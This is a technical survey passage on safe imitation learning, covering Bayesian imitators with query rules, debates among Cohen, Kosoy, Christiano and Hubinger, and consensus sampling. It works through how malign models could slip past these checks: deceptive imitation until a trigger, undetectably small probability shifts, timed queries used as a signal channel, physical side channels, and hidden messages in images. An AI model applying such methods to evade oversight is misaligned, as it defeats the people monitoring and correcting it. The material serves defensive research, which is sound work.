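With ε = 0.001, p₀ = 0.4 and p₁ = 0.3, the imitator takes action 0. Even if all the malign weight is on action 0, the honest models still give it 0.399, against 0.3 for action 1. Malign models can cause a query when the honest models are almost evenly split, but they can't make the imitator act against the honest majority.

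While the remaining weight is much larger than ε, a query happens only if p₀ and p₁ are within ε of each other, so each answer removes about half of the weight. This can happen about log₂(1/ε) times before the remaining weight is of order ε. Each further answer removes at least one model, and every model has weight at least δ, so there can be roughly ε/δ more queries. The total number of queries is O(log(1/ε) + ε/δ).

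With ε = 0.001 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the two parts are about 10 and 1,000, compared with up to a million queries if every wrong model had to err separately. In Christiano's case, nearly all the weight is on malign models and the true model has 1/N of the total, so ε/δ is close to N and the formula gives the same answer as before.

This imitator makes fewer queries but is safe only in a weaker sense. When most non-malign models are wrong, it follows them without asking, even if the true model's prediction differs. Kosoy therefore had to assume that a predictor made up only of non-malign models is safe, and she wanted a formal justification for this. Earlier in the same debate, she had noted that a series of actions can be dangerous even if each one comes from a harmless model. The minimum rule doesn't need the assumption, because the true model can block any action by itself.

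Christiano agreed that the algorithm settled the question of how many queries are needed for deterministic demonstrators. For demonstrators that act partly at random, he expected a limit of order ε²/δ², or a million in the example instead of a thousand. Malign models could then make small changes to the probabilities, which take longer to detect than clearly false predictions.

### How much weight the malign models have

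Both rules become impractical if ε/δ is very large. Under a prior that favours short programs, each additional bit halves a program's weight. If the honest model is 100 bits longer than the malign ones, ε/δ is at least 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. Christiano assigned significant probability to a ratio at least this large. A model of a person might take a trillion bits, and he would have been surprised if the shortest honest and malign versions differed in length by less than one part in a billion, which is 1,000 bits.

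michaelcohen's best guess was that the honest model would be the shorter one. A malign program has to work out what the demonstrator will really do and then decide when to lie about it. Without the second part, it would be an honest program with fewer instructions.

Christiano replied that a program can be shorter than one of its parts, because a short program can generate a much longer one and then run it. For example, a few simple laws of physics might produce a universe whose inhabitants compute an accurate description of the demonstrator, and that description could be far longer than the laws. He added that if michaelcohen were right, no query rule would be needed, because the engineers could use the simplest model that fits. michaelcohen agreed that this was his main view and said he worked on the problem in case it was wrong.

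The number of malign models also matters. michaelcohen observed that one query is enough to stop a single malign model, even one with a thousand times the true model's weight. Christiano replied that if a malign program is 100 bits shorter than the honest one, there are about 2¹⁰⁰ malign programs with at least as much weight as the honest one, since 100 bits can be added in that many ways. If the extra bits did nothing, all these programs would err at the same moment, and one query would rule them all out. But the bits could instead specify when each program errs, so the programs might err at 2¹⁰⁰ different times.

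Malign programs might also learn faster than honest ones. Christiano suggested that the beings inside a malign program could replace the engineers' prior with a better one and so identify the demonstrator's policy from less data. Kosoy conceded the related point that a hypothesis about the world has to specify where in that world the data come from, and that "a place where a false prediction would be very useful" may be a short way to do so.

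She proposed a prior that gives every hypothesis a large allowance for this part of the description, so that malign programs gain nothing by shortening it. Christiano found the approach frightening, because an attacker could exploit any flaw that remained. Kosoy thought most flaws would favour honest and malign programs about equally. The debate ended without a way to estimate ε/δ. With proposed values as far apart as one and 10³⁰, engineers have very little basis for choosing α.

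### Removing the true model from the top set

Hubinger described a group of cooperating malign models that together start with more weight than the true model. They copy the true model's predictions exactly until the imitator no longer consults it, and then all give the same false prediction. The imitator would act on that prediction because no model left in the top set would predict anything different.

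A malign model can't overtake the true model by copying it, because identical predictions leave their relative weights unchanged. As other models lose weight, the true model's share grows. To overtake it, a malign model has to assign higher probability than the true model does to the actions the demonstrator takes, which requires luck.

If a large group of malign models covers every possible outcome, one of them is sure to be right. Suppose the demonstrator tosses a fair coin ten times, and 1,024 malign models each predict a different sequence of results with certainty. The true model gives heads and tails a probability of one half each. All 1,025 models start with equal weight. If they are all in the top set, the imitator queries at every toss. After ten tosses, the malign model that predicted every result correctly has 1,024 times the true model's weight, and the other 1,023 have none.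 The true model's share of the total weight is still 1/1,025, as it was at the start.

michaelcohen answered Hubinger with an instance of the theorem that the reciprocal of the true model's weight never rises on average. If α is low enough, the group of malign models will probably never succeed in exploiting the query rule. If α is too high, the group won't have to wait long to do so.

Holtman's case of 10¹⁰ equally weighted models shows what happens when α is too high. Each wrong model has a different goal, but all of them represent the world accurately, including the fact that the demonstrator has a hammer and will smash the imitator if it misbehaves. They therefore all predict the expected actions until the demonstrator is distracted, and then all predict the same action, which kills the demonstrator. With α = 10⁻⁴, the top set almost certainly excludes the true model, so the models in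 it agree and the imitator kills the demonstrator without asking for help.

The theorem gives no protection here, because its bound on a probability, α/w, is a million, and only a bound below 1 is useful. With α = 10⁻¹², α/w is 0.01, every model starts in the top set, and the true model stays there with probability at least 99 per cent. Holtman agreed that the scheme works when α is below the reciprocal of the number of models. However, lowering α this far makes the limit on queries much weaker. With two actions, S, the bound on the summed cubes of the query probabilities, is about 5 × 10⁴⁷.

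Holtman also described what happens after the killing. The remaining models now predict different next actions, so the imitator queries the demonstrator, who is dead and gives no answer. The imitator treats this as a choice to do nothing. Models that predict any other action lose their weight, and the imitator eventually stops acting. It has learned to predict its demonstrator correctly, but only after its own action changed the demonstrator's behavior. michaelcohen had said several times that wrong models would lose their weight once they erred, and in this example they do, but only after the demonstrator is dead.

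### Small shifts in probability

Even with the true model in the top set, a malign model can influence which way the van goes if the demonstrator acts partly at random. Suppose the driver passes puddles on the left or right with equal probability, and a malign model in the top set assigns probability 1 to the driver going left. The lowest probabilities in the set are 0.5 for left and 0 for right, so the imitator queries with the remaining probability, 0.5. The driver goes left in half of those queries, so the van passes on the left with probability 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75, and on the right with probability 0.25.

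This attack doesn't last. At each step, there is a 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 chance that the imitator queries and the driver goes right, which rules out the malign model. On average, the model survives for four steps, each with an extra 0.25 chance of "left", so it causes one extra pass on the left.

A more patient model makes a smaller change. Let it give "left" a probability of 0.5 + x and "right" 0.5 − x.

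1. The lowest probabilities are 0.5 for left and 0.5 − x for right, so the imitator queries with probability x.
2. The van passes on the left with probability 0.5 + x/2. Half of the claimed shift becomes real.
3. Each query provides evidence against the malign model equal to the KL divergence from the true prediction to its own, which is −½ ln(1 − 4x²), or about 2x² when x is small.
4. The expected evidence per step is therefore about x × 2x² = 2x³.

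Suppose the malign model and the true one start with equal weight and α is 10⁻⁶. The malign model then stays in the top set until the evidence against it reaches about ln 1,000,000, or 13.8. Halving the shift halves the gain but cuts the evidence to an eighth, so over a given number of steps, the malign model gains most by spreading this evidence evenly.

| Steps | Shift x | Probability of "left" | Queries | Extra passes on the left |
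|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.088 | 0.544 | 880 | 440 |
| 1 million | 0.019 | 0.5095 | 19,000 | 9,500 |
| 1 billion | 0.0019 | 0.50095 | 1.9 million | 950,000 |

The total gain is proportional to t^(2/3), where t is the number of steps, so it grows without limit even though the gain per step approaches zero. If "left" and "right" stood for two suppliers, 9,500 extra orders in a million could be worth a lot to one of them. An outside observer could notice the excess, since chance alone would rarely move the count by more than about 1,000. If k malign models take turns, the gain is about k^(1/3) times as large, so a thousand models gain about ten times as much as one.

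A slower attack may never end because, as michaelcohen warned in reply to Kosoy, probabilities can approach zero and still have an infinite sum. If the shift at step t is 1/(10√t), the expected evidence over all time is only about 0.005, so the malign model will probably keep almost all of its weight forever. It gains about 0.1√t extra passes, or 100 in a million steps. That is a fifth of the standard deviation of the count, so it is very hard to notice.

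All of these shifts are between actions that the demonstrator might take anyway. By the (1 + θ) inequality, no action can become more than twice as likely at any step, and an action with probability zero stays at zero. If a driver makes some dangerous mistake with probability 0.01, a malign model can raise this to 0.0199 at a chosen step, but has a 98 per cent chance of being refuted at that step. Such shifts are therefore better suited to gaining from a long series of ordinary choices than to causing a particular disaster.

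### Choosing when the imitator queries

A malign model can also cause a query at any time by disagreeing. Demski regards this as the most serious objection to the scheme. For example, a self-driving car might query its driver during an emergency manoeuvre. More generally, any query has some effect on the world, and a malign model could time a query so that its effect leads to a catastrophe.

In a comment on Demski's post, michaelcohen replied that the car would be no worse off than without the malign model. The imitator copies what the driver does when called on, so if the driver would crash when given only a last-second warning, accurate models predict the crash and the imitator crashes without asking. The engineers could avoid this by alerting the driver a few seconds before a likely query and recording only what the driver does once alert, though some of the alerts would be false alarms.

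He also estimated how much a malign model could communicate. A model can trigger one query by predicting falsely, but it then loses its weight. Choosing which of a million steps to query on conveys about 20 bits, too few for a harmful program or plan. The engineers could obscure the message by adding random queries, say at one step in a million, and malign models that tried to combine their messages would have to rely on the others not to interfere.

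Demski wasn't persuaded, and assumed that a sufficiently intelligent agent could exploit any channel to the outside world. michaelcohen thought this assumption was sensible for choosing research projects but a poor way to estimate the danger, because it treats a 20-bit channel the same as an unlimited one.

The figure of one query applies to a model that is flatly wrong about a predictable demonstrator. The patient model in the table is involved in 19,000 queries in a million steps, although it controls only their probability, not their exact timing. A billion malign models that err separately could together cause a billion queries. How much they could communicate therefore depends on the same unknown ratio as the number of queries.

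The engineers can't finish all the queries in a safe setting, either. Demski points out that if the models are programs up to a certain length, the best upper bound on how long the imitator takes to converge grows faster than any computable function of that length, because even a short program can count to an enormous number before it errs. So someone has to remain available to answer queries for as long as the imitator is in use.

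Waiting for an answer may also be unsafe. Kosoy's algorithm assumes that a query never makes a safe situation dangerous, which she said was open to question. Christiano suggested that many imitators with similar models might all stop and query at the same time. If they ran a whole transport system, the stoppage could itself be a disaster, even though one van waiting for its driver is only a nuisance.

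### Whether imitators would turn malign at all

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that even an ordinary advanced imitator, without a query rule, would be very unlikely to cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people would accept its extinction if they had such control. An imitator that gained control and accepted extinction would be an extremely poor imitation of a person, and training pushes it towards good imitation. They conclude that anyone who predicts such an outcome needs a rigorous argument, and they reject six arguments that others have made.

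One is Christiano's alien scenario. To explain the data, the aliens' program has to specify that intelligent beings are broadcasting samples from important and exploitable worlds, and that our world happened to be the sample. Cohen and Hutter think it is simpler to treat the data as a sample from such worlds, without the beings. Both explanations have to specify our world and where in it the data come from, so including the beings doesn't simplify that part. If the explanation with the beings were simpler, we ought to believe it about our own lives.

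Christiano had already answered versions of both points in the 2021 debate. His reply about subroutines applies to the first, because the shortest way to define "important and exploitable worlds" might be to describe a simple universe in which beings work out which worlds those are. On the second, Kosoy had argued that if malign simulations explained the data best, we would probably be living in one, though she later withdrew the argument. Christiano responded that a good prediction program may concentrate on the parts of reality that matter most, but this doesn't imply that reality itself works that way.

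Cohen and Hutter also reject an argument about neural networks, which they adapt from a 2019 paper by Hubinger and colleagues. In this story, a network trained to imitate people contains a planning component. It imitates well during training, so that training won't change it, and pursues its own goal afterwards. They give two objections:

- The component owes its existence to accurate predictions alone, so it has no reason to think about a world that lasts beyond the next adjustment of the network.
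- Its only useful job during training is to approve the output of another part that predicts the human. A part that always said "yes" would do this equally well, so training would gradually wear the planner away.

They concede that the second objection isn't conclusive, since it depends on the network's design. It is also no reason to worry less about malign models in a Bayesian imitator, because Bayesian updating changes only the weights assigned to fixed programs and can't gradually remove part of one.

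The other four arguments concern imitators that contain or describe planning:

- A part of the imitator that decides what to think about might seize the world's resources to improve its predictions. Cohen and Hutter reply that the simplest account of its own actions would include only their effects inside the computation.
- An imitator that can simulate human planning must contain the ability to plan. They answer that a plan stored in a computer's memory does nothing unless something carries it out.
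- "Achieve this goal as well as possible" may be a simpler description of behaviour than "achieve it as a human would". They object that a model has to fit all the data, and nothing people have done looks like taking over the world to make sure of success.
- A language model might continue a story about an AI that takes over. They point out that the human author it imitates couldn't write a plan that would really work.

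Grilo (2024) posted a preprint of the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, where one reader challenged its basic argument. The reader said that nobody has ever had total power over humanity, so there is no record of what people would do with it, and that some would surely use it to subjugate everyone else. The reply was that very few people would want human extinction, as opposed to subjugation, and that many imitators would exist at once, none of which would gain such power overnight. The reader also expected imitation to be safe, but because it was unlikely to give an AI such power.

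The basic argument also assumes that imitation stays good in new situations. Without a query rule, a Bayesian imitator can't guarantee this, as the example of models C and D on the verge of the road showed. A malign model is a more extreme case, because it imitates perfectly until it chooses to stop. High accuracy on the record so far is therefore compatible with both the safe outcome and the dangerous one.

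## The assumptions behind the guarantee

A query rule protects a Bayesian imitator in new situations only if several assumptions hold. The true demonstrator must be among its models, α must be small enough, and the world must respond to the imitator as it would to the demonstrator. Someone must also be available to answer queries. Cohen and colleagues call the first two requirements the main weaknesses of their results.

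### When no model is exactly right

michaelcohen argued that realizability is easier to satisfy for an imitator than for an agent that models the world. Such an agent has to fit inside the world it models, but an imitator models only the demonstrator, so it can simply be larger than the demonstrator. Demski still found the assumption unrealistic. Even if a person's behaviour were fully deterministic, Demski estimated that the imitator would need at least 10¹⁰⁰ models for one of them to match that person's brain exactly. If they all had equal prior weight, the constant S in the bounds would exceed 10⁴⁰⁰.

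Without an exact model, the imitator can stop asking for help while it is still wrong. Suppose a driver passes puddles on the left or right with equal probability. The imitator has two equally weighted models, which give "left" probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4.

1. The lowest probability is 0.4 for each side, so the imitator queries with probability 0.2.
2. Each answer multiplies or divides the ratio of the two weights by 1.5, with equal probability, so the ratio wanders at random.
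3. If α is 10⁻⁶, a model leaves the top set when the answers have favoured the other one 35 more times. On average this takes 35², or 1,225, queries.
4. The top set then has one member, which can't disagree with itself. The imitator never queries again, so its weights never change.

From then on, the van passes on the left with probability 0.6 or 0.4, depending on which model was excluded by chance. Reducing α to 10⁻¹² only postpones the exclusion to about 4,800 queries. The excluded model might also have been the only one to predict correctly that the driver brakes for a child. If no child has appeared by then, the imitator loses that prediction because of evidence about puddles.

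Cohen and colleagues do not cover approximate models in their theorems, but they think it plausible that if the best approximation makes a bad event unlikely, the imitator will too. This follows for actions the imitator takes by itself while the approximation is in the top set, but the approximation may not stay in that set. The top-set theorem relies on the reciprocal of the true model's weight never rising on average. In the puddle example, the reciprocal of either model's weight starts at 2 and rises to an average of 2.08 after one query.

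Kosoy's suggested remedy is infra-Bayesianism, a theory in which a hypothesis can leave part of the world unspecified. Each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, and the agent prepares for the worst one in the set. For example, a hypothesis could specify only that the driver goes left with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6, which is true. If the imitator applied the minimum rule to this range, it would avoid the false confidence in the example, but it would query at a fifth of all puddles forever, so queries would no longer become rare. Kosoy said in 2021 that she had some idea of how to use the theory for imitation, while Christiano was unsure it would work.

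### Choosing α without knowing the prior weight

The engineers have to set α below the true model's prior weight, w, without knowing which model is true. Cohen and colleagues offer no general method for estimating w, because it depends on the prior. If the prior favours short programs, w also depends on the programming language. If a demonstrator policy takes 40 more bits to write in one language than in another, its weight in the first language is about a trillionth of its weight in the second, and there is no clear way to choose the language.

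If α is too low, the engineers will notice the large number of queries. An α that is too high is harder to detect, because the true model may be excluded, leaving models that agree with one another. Queries then become rare, just as they do when learning succeeds.

Letting the demonstrator act alone at first can raise w, but not relative to the weight of malign models that copy the true model. If such models have 2¹⁰⁰ times the true model's weight, w stays below 2⁻¹⁰⁰ no matter how long this lasts, so α has to be below 10⁻³⁰.

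Kosoy's delegative agent also needs parameters that the engineers may not know, including how often its advisor takes the best action. Kosoy said that engineers who don't know them can make them depend on how far ahead the agent plans, so that her assumptions eventually become true. The engineers then know that the agent's losses will fade, but not how large they will be. michaelcohen answered that setting α requires only one guess, about the prior, and not a guess about how likely the demonstrator is to fall into each possible trap. Shrinking α over time to avoid even that guess wouldn't be safe, since an agent with only one car needs protection from the start.

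### When it matters who acts

The KL bound and the bound on unlikely events also require fairness, meaning that it must not matter who chose an action. Kosoy pointed out that "the user takes this action" and "the AI takes this action" are different physical events, and that a malign model might exploit the difference.

This can matter a lot for the sales representative who emails clients. Suppose a client leaves with probability 0.001 after each message from a person, and 0.01 after each message from a program. Even if the imitator writes exactly what the demonstrator would have written, the client has only a 5 per cent chance of staying through 300 of its messages, compared with 74 per cent for the demonstrator's. The problem gets worse as the imitator learns, because it asks for help less often and so sends more of the messages itself. Cohen and colleagues respond that it's unclear what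 imitation would achieve in such a world. That is a good reason to exclude the case from a theorem, but such cases may still be common.

Using an imitator can also change how the demonstrator behaves. A driver who takes over once a week may be less alert or out of practice. The top-set and convergence theorems still apply, because a demonstrator model can depend on the record of queries. However, the imitator then converges to the behaviour of a driver who only takes over occasionally, which may differ from how the driver would have behaved without an imitator.

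In an extreme example from Holtman, the imitator kills its demonstrator and then learns from the demonstrator's silence to do nothing. Holtman observed that, by the convergence theorem, this is successful imitation of a demonstrator whose policy had always led to that death. In the theorem, the policy is a fixed rule that gives an action for every history, but the imitator's design affects which histories occur. Holtman recommends causal models, which can represent how the imitator's actions change the demonstrator.

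A low enough α would very probably prevent the killing, but a demonstrator can also stop responding because of illness or a broken connection, and the imitator would learn from that silence in the same way. If engineers programmed the imitator to ignore unanswered queries, it would avoid learning something false but would still have nobody to ask.

### Side effects of computation

The theorems assume that running a model affects the world only through the imitator's actions and queries. A real computer also gives off heat and radio signals, and a malign model might compute in a way that exploits them. A small posterior weight doesn't prevent this attack, because the imitator has to run even models far outside the top set to update their weights.

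The best defence Kosoy knew of was homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer process data without decrypting it. The hardware handles only encrypted data, which makes it much harder for a program to control the physical traces it leaves. The method adds a lot of computation to an algorithm that is already impractical.

Cohen and Hutter argue that a planning component inside an ordinary imitator would be very unlikely to try such an attack. Engineers build computers so that programs don't affect the outside world by accident. Before the first attack, the component would therefore have no evidence that its computations had outside effects. The simplest explanation of its experience would include no such effects, so it would have no reason to look for them. This argument works best for a component that learns what its actions do from experience. In Christiano's alien scenario, by contrast,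 the model already contains beings who have worked out that they are in a simulation, and they might infer that the computer has side effects without having observed any.

### Gradient descent finds one network

Gradient descent trains a neural network by repeatedly making small changes to its parameters that reduce its error. Hubinger's main objection to the Bayesian analysis was that gradient descent is a local search. It finds one network that fits the data and is easy to reach, whereas the minimum rule needs a set of plausible models that includes the true one. If the easiest network to reach is malign, training can produce it even if an honest network exists elsewhere.

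Kosoy answered that any effective learning algorithm must approximate Bayesian learning to some degree. She suggested training many networks from different random starting points to get something like a top set. Hubinger doubted this would work, because networks that go through the same training tend to behave alike, and there is evidence that larger networks vary even less. Another participant worried that all the networks in an ensemble might share the same errors and that none might resemble the real demonstrator. michaelcohen agreed that this could happen and said he had claimed to solve the problem only in theory, for idealised Bayesian reasoning.

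He also argued that a system that considered only the easiest hypothesis could hardly do science, or work out which of two things a speaker meant. A capable predictor must therefore compare many hypotheses, probably including any that a person could think of. Hubinger replied that gradient descent doesn't have to compare them itself, because it can find a network that does. But engineers can't easily tell how much weight such a network gives each of its internal hypotheses, or ensure that the true hypothesis can block an action.

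Kosoy's most detailed proposal was to train a network to recognise when it should ask. The training would use computer-generated worlds in which the true probabilities are known.

- Let p be the network's predicted probability of an outcome and q the true probability. For each outcome, calculate (p + ε)/(q + ε), where ε is a small constant, and let M be the largest of these ratios.
- A prediction earns 1 − (1 − δ)M, where δ is another small constant. A query earns 0.

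With δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, a perfect prediction scores 0.1. Predicting 0.2 for an action whose true probability is 0.1 makes M at least 1.91 and scores at most −0.72, so asking would have been better. Predicting is better than asking only if no ratio exceeds about 1.11. Like the minimum rule, this discourages the network from overstating the probability of any action.

Hubinger objected that good results in training don't reveal what a network is trying to do. It might behave well until it receives the factors of RSA-2048, a published number too large for anyone to factor, so nobody could test for this. Kosoy answered that her artificial worlds would contain no information about ours. If realizability holds, the real world is like one more draw from the same collection of worlds, so the network can't distinguish training from use. Hubinger thought that any competitive system would also need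 real data, which would give it information about our world. By the end, Hubinger accepted that the difficulty lay in realizability as Kosoy defined it, but seriously doubted the assumption would hold in practice.

Even if gradient descent could find the right models, running them could take too much computation. Christiano noted that efficient systems probably run one hypothesis most of the time. Kosoy's threshold algorithm might multiply the computation needed for each prediction by the ratio of the malign models' prior weight to the true model's, which Christiano feared could be astronomical.

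### A fallible and busy demonstrator

The theorems compare the imitator with its demonstrator, so the demonstrator's faults count as correct behaviour. If a driver runs one red light in a thousand, an accurate imitator does the same, and so does every copy of it. One participant in the debate doubted plans built on imitations of people because people themselves have poor safety properties.

The theorems also assume that the demonstrator answers within the same step. ALVINN made 25 steering decisions a second, so a driver who needs one second to react would miss 25 of them. The imitator would need a safe action to take in the meantime, and the minimum rule doesn't provide one.

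Kosoy responded to Christiano's case of many imitators that all stop at once by proposing to deploy fewer of them. People could start with one AI project that researches how to organise the world, instead of running trillions of robots under human supervision. An interruption to research would do less damage than an interruption to transport, but the project would have to find a better way to organise the world than its designers could.

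### Imitating someone who goes on learning

People who study a subject for months can end up doing things they couldn't do at the start. Byrnes (2026), in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, argues that today's kind of imitator can't copy this process. For example, a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, could watch another network learn the video game Breakout. The learner would start with random moves and change its own parameters over a million rounds of trial and error. Engineers would then freeze the transformer's parameters and let it play. Byrnes expects that it would not keep improving over the next 10 million moves to a level far beyond anything it had seen.

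The reason is that a transformer can represent only a limited set of hypotheses. A predictor that considered every computable program would eventually find the learning algorithm and run it. Training a transformer can find only the fixed network that best approximates the algorithm, and that network would have to reproduce the effects of millions of parameter changes without changing its own parameters. Byrnes thinks a language model can imitate a person as they are today, or after a month of studying category theory, but not how they would develop over years in a field missing from the training data.

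*What are the real problems of continual learning?* (2026) notes that most current AI systems don't improve throughout their existence as people do. But a language model can write notes and read them later, and one of Byrnes's commenters argued that this could substitute for changing the model's parameters. Byrnes proposed a test, which nobody had yet done: train a model on data without any linear algebra, then give it the textbooks to read. Byrnes predicted that the model couldn't build on them, because it rereads the books each time it produces a word and has too few layers to understand matrices, then matrix multiplication, then everything that depends on it. The commenter replied that reinforcement learning could teach a model to write explanations that its own early layers can use quickly.

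Another commenter trained a small network on 50-step examples to imitate a standard method for choosing between slot machines, and the network continued to learn successfully up to step 100. That is some evidence against a strict limit, but 100 steps is very far from millions. The achievements of current language models can't settle the question either, because the leading ones are reward-seeking agents that training keeps close to an imitator, rather than pure imitators, as Cohen and colleagues point out in their paper on KL constraints.

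In principle, the Bayesian imitator can better model a demonstrator who learns, because its models can be learning programs and it keeps learning from queries. But people learn partly from practice, and a demonstrator who acts only when queried gets less practice. The demonstrator's skills then depend on who has been acting, so the fairness assumption fails again.

Cole Wyeth disagrees with Byrnes that the obstacle is fundamental. He suggests that engineers could start with a family of algorithms that update their own parameters, then use imitation to find the one that behaves and learns like a particular person. Byrnes accepted that this could work in principle, but someone would first have to invent a good enough family.

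### Chains of imitation

An imitator that only matches its demonstrator may be unable to compete with AI systems trained in other ways. One proposed remedy is iterated distillation and amplification, in which a person works with several imitators on tasks too hard for the person alone, engineers train a new imitator on the results, and the process repeats. A participant in the 2021 debate objected that even a small drift at each stage could build up.

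Kosoy replied that the chain just makes the imitation last longer, and that a smaller α would compensate for this with a bounded drawback. She added that the combined system would soon become too complex to model exactly, so the realizability assumption would fail. michaelcohen thought the bounds for the separate stages could be combined but would grow.

How fast they grow depends on the event. If an event is impossible for the first demonstrator, it stays impossible unless the true model drops out of the top set at some stage. If α/w is one in a million at each stage, the risk of that happening over ten stages is at most one in 100,000. For events that are rare but possible, the existing theorem gives no useful bound over a chain of stages. In the earlier example with 1,000 steps, the theorem guarantees a probability of at most 1 per cent after one stage only if the event's starting probability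 is below about 10^(−3,400,000). For the same guarantee after two stages, the starting probability would have to be as low as e^(−x), where x has more than a million digits.

Many imitators working on one answer need similar precision. If each of N imitators multiplies the probability of catastrophe by 1 + ε, together they can multiply it by (1 + ε)^N. With N = 1,000, this factor is about 21,000 if ε = 0.01, but 2.7 if ε = 0.001. Christiano therefore thought ε might have to be as small as 1/N, and nobody has proved that the imitator can achieve this.

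Wyeth's own proposal, adversarially robust augmentation and distillation, would raise intelligence in small steps. A trusted person, the principal, consults a slightly more intelligent AI advisor. They communicate only through a protocol designed so that advice can't make the principal worse off on average. Engineers then train an imitator on the pair's decisions, and the imitator becomes the next principal and consults a more intelligent advisor. For this training step, Wyeth relies on Cohen and Hutter's argument that imitation is probably safe.

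One of Wyeth's examples shows how the principal could use advice without trusting it. The principal can take 6 dollars or accept a gamble on one of ten coded numbers, drawn at random. Each number pays either 10 dollars or nothing, and decoding it shows which. If the advisor decodes seven winning numbers, the gamble is worth at least 7 dollars on average, even if the other three lose, so the principal should accept. If the advisor decodes only five winning numbers, it may have hidden five losing ones, so the gamble is only guaranteed to be worth 5 dollars on average. But if the principal knows that the advisor couldn't decode the other five, it knows the advisor didn't hide them because they lose. If each of those five then has an even chance of winning, the gamble is worth 7.50 dollars on average.

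The protocol for real decisions doesn't exist yet. Byrnes objected that copying the pair into an imitator that can't keep learning would lose much of the ability gained, and that the advisors might share an interest in escaping human control. Wyeth thought shared goals unlikely if each advisor came from a separate training run, but estimated a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe even if everyone did everything right. Wyeth later doubted that the plan would work, because a language model can do an enormous amount of computation during training and store the results, so the principal can't be sure which problems are too hard for the advisor.

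## Practical substitutes, and reward-seeking agents built on an imitator

Nobody has built the Bayesian imitator at a useful scale, because it would have to run every model in an enormous collection. But engineers can build a system that runs a handful of trained models and declines to answer when they disagree. Developers also use imitators to restrain reward-seeking agents, and they train the leading language models this way. The same inequality protects both kinds of system by requiring that they not make any action much more likely than a trustworthy policy would.

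### Consensus sampling

Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, combine k models, at least s of which are safe, without knowing which ones. Their algorithm needs the probability that each model gives to a whole response. For a language model, this can be computed by multiplying its probabilities for the successive tokens. The engineers choose a maximum number of attempts, R. Each attempt has three steps.

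1. Pick one of the k models at random and let it write a response.
2. Find the probability that each model gives to this response, and divide the average of the s lowest probabilities by the average of all k.
3. Return the response with a probability equal to this ratio. Otherwise, try again.

After R failed attempts, the algorithm abstains.

In one attempt, the chance of proposing a particular response is the average of all k probabilities. Multiplying this by the ratio in step 2 gives the chance of returning the response, which is the average of the s lowest probabilities. That can't be more than the average over the s safest models, because no choice of s models has a lower average. With R attempts, the chance is at most R times as large. Summing over all harmful responses, the risk of returning one is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models. This bound holds however the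 other models behave, and nobody has to specify which responses are harmful.

Let Z be the sum, over all possible responses, of the average of the s lowest probabilities for each response. Each attempt succeeds with probability Z, so the probability that all R attempts fail and the algorithm abstains is (1 − Z)^R.

Suppose k = 3, s = 2 and R = 5. Two identical models give a harmful response with probability 0.01, and the third always gives that response. Picking a model at random would produce it with probability (0.01 + 0.01 + 1)/3 = 0.34. Under consensus sampling, each attempt returns it with probability 0.01, the average of the two lowest probabilities. The third model gives every harmless response a probability of zero, so the average of the two lowest is half the probability that the other models assign. Harmless responses therefore contribute 0.99/2 = 0.495 to Z, which is 0.505 in total.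 The algorithm abstains with probability (1 − 0.505)⁵, or about 3 per cent, and returns the harmful response with probability 0.019, which is below the theorem's limit of 0.05.

With s = 1 and R = 1, the algorithm's probability of returning a given response is the lowest probability that any model assigns to it. This is the minimum rule of Cohen and colleagues applied to whole responses, with abstention in place of a query. In the example, the third model would block every harmless response. The algorithm would abstain 99 per cent of the time and return a harmful response the other 1 per cent.

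A higher s stops a single bad model from blocking everything, but the engineers then need s safe models instead of one. The Bayesian imitator can let any top model block an action because each block leads to a query, and the demonstrator's answers eventually discredit a bad model. Consensus sampling does not learn from abstaining, so a bad model can block indefinitely. Its guarantee also covers only one prompt at a time. If the three models faced 100 independent prompts like the one in the example, the chance of at least one harmful response would be about 86 per cent.

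### When harmless models hardly overlap

The overlap of two models is the lower of their probabilities for each response, added up over all responses. It is 1 if the models are identical and 0 if they never give the same response. If two of three models are safe and have an overlap of 0.2, Kalai and colleagues prove that the algorithm abstains with probability at most 0.9^R, where R is the number of attempts it is allowed. Lowering this limit to 3 per cent takes 33 attempts, which also raises the limit on risk to 33 times the risk of the safe models.

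Harmless differences in style can make the overlap far smaller. If two models each choose between two punctuation styles 1,000 times in a long text, and one picks the first style 50 per cent of the time and the other 60 per cent, the overlap is about 0.14 per cent, assuming the choices are independent. If a third model gives no probability to any text the other two could write, there is about a 50 per cent chance that 1,000 attempts all fail.

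Kalai and colleagues point out that a good language model tends to keep to the style it started with, so the choices may not be independent. But they concede that overlap between current models may be tiny for long responses, and experiments by Vyas and colleagues in 2023 found little overlap even between models trained by the same method. A lack of overlap is less of a problem for yes-or-no decisions or chemical formulas. For longer responses, Kalai and colleagues suggest having a small model write the response using hints from large models, because the small model is probably too weak to hide anything harmful in its text. They haven't tested this.

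### Hidden messages in images

Consensus sampling is most useful against harms that nobody can detect by inspecting a response, such as a secret message hidden in an ordinary-looking picture. Kalai and colleagues tested this with Janus-Pro-7B, a model that generates images token by token. Two of the three sources were ordinary copies of the model. The third hid a made-up 20-digit credit card number in each image, and a decoder recovered the number from all 150 of its images. The table gives the results for 30 prompts with s = 2. The predicted rates are (1 − Z)^R with Z = 0.5.

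| Attempts allowed | Predicted abstention (%) | Observed abstention (%) | Images with the hidden number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 37 | 0 |
| 2 | 25 | 23 | 0 |
| 3 | 12.5 | 10 | 0 |
| 4 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

Picking a source at random would return a hidden number a third of the time. With only 30 prompts, the true rate under consensus sampling could still be as high as 12 per cent, but the theory gives a much stronger reason to expect almost none, since an ordinary image is extremely unlikely to contain a given 67-bit number by chance. Using the same model for both safe sources made the test easier, because their overlap was complete.

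In a second experiment, the responses were strings of 64 bits. One safe source chose 0 or 1 with equal probability, the other chose 1 with probability 0.52, and the unsafe source hid a message of 1 to 16 bits. Longer messages were easier to suppress. A given one-bit message appears in half of the first source's strings, which gives the algorithm little basis for rejecting a string that carries it, but a given 16-bit message appears in only one of every 65,536.

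Kalai and colleagues also limit how much information the bad models can pass on. They show that the algorithm is equivalent to drawing R responses from the safe models and letting the bad models influence only which response it returns, if any. That is a choice among R + 1 options, which carries at most 2.6 bits when R = 5. At that rate, leaking a 67-bit card number would take at least 26 prompts.

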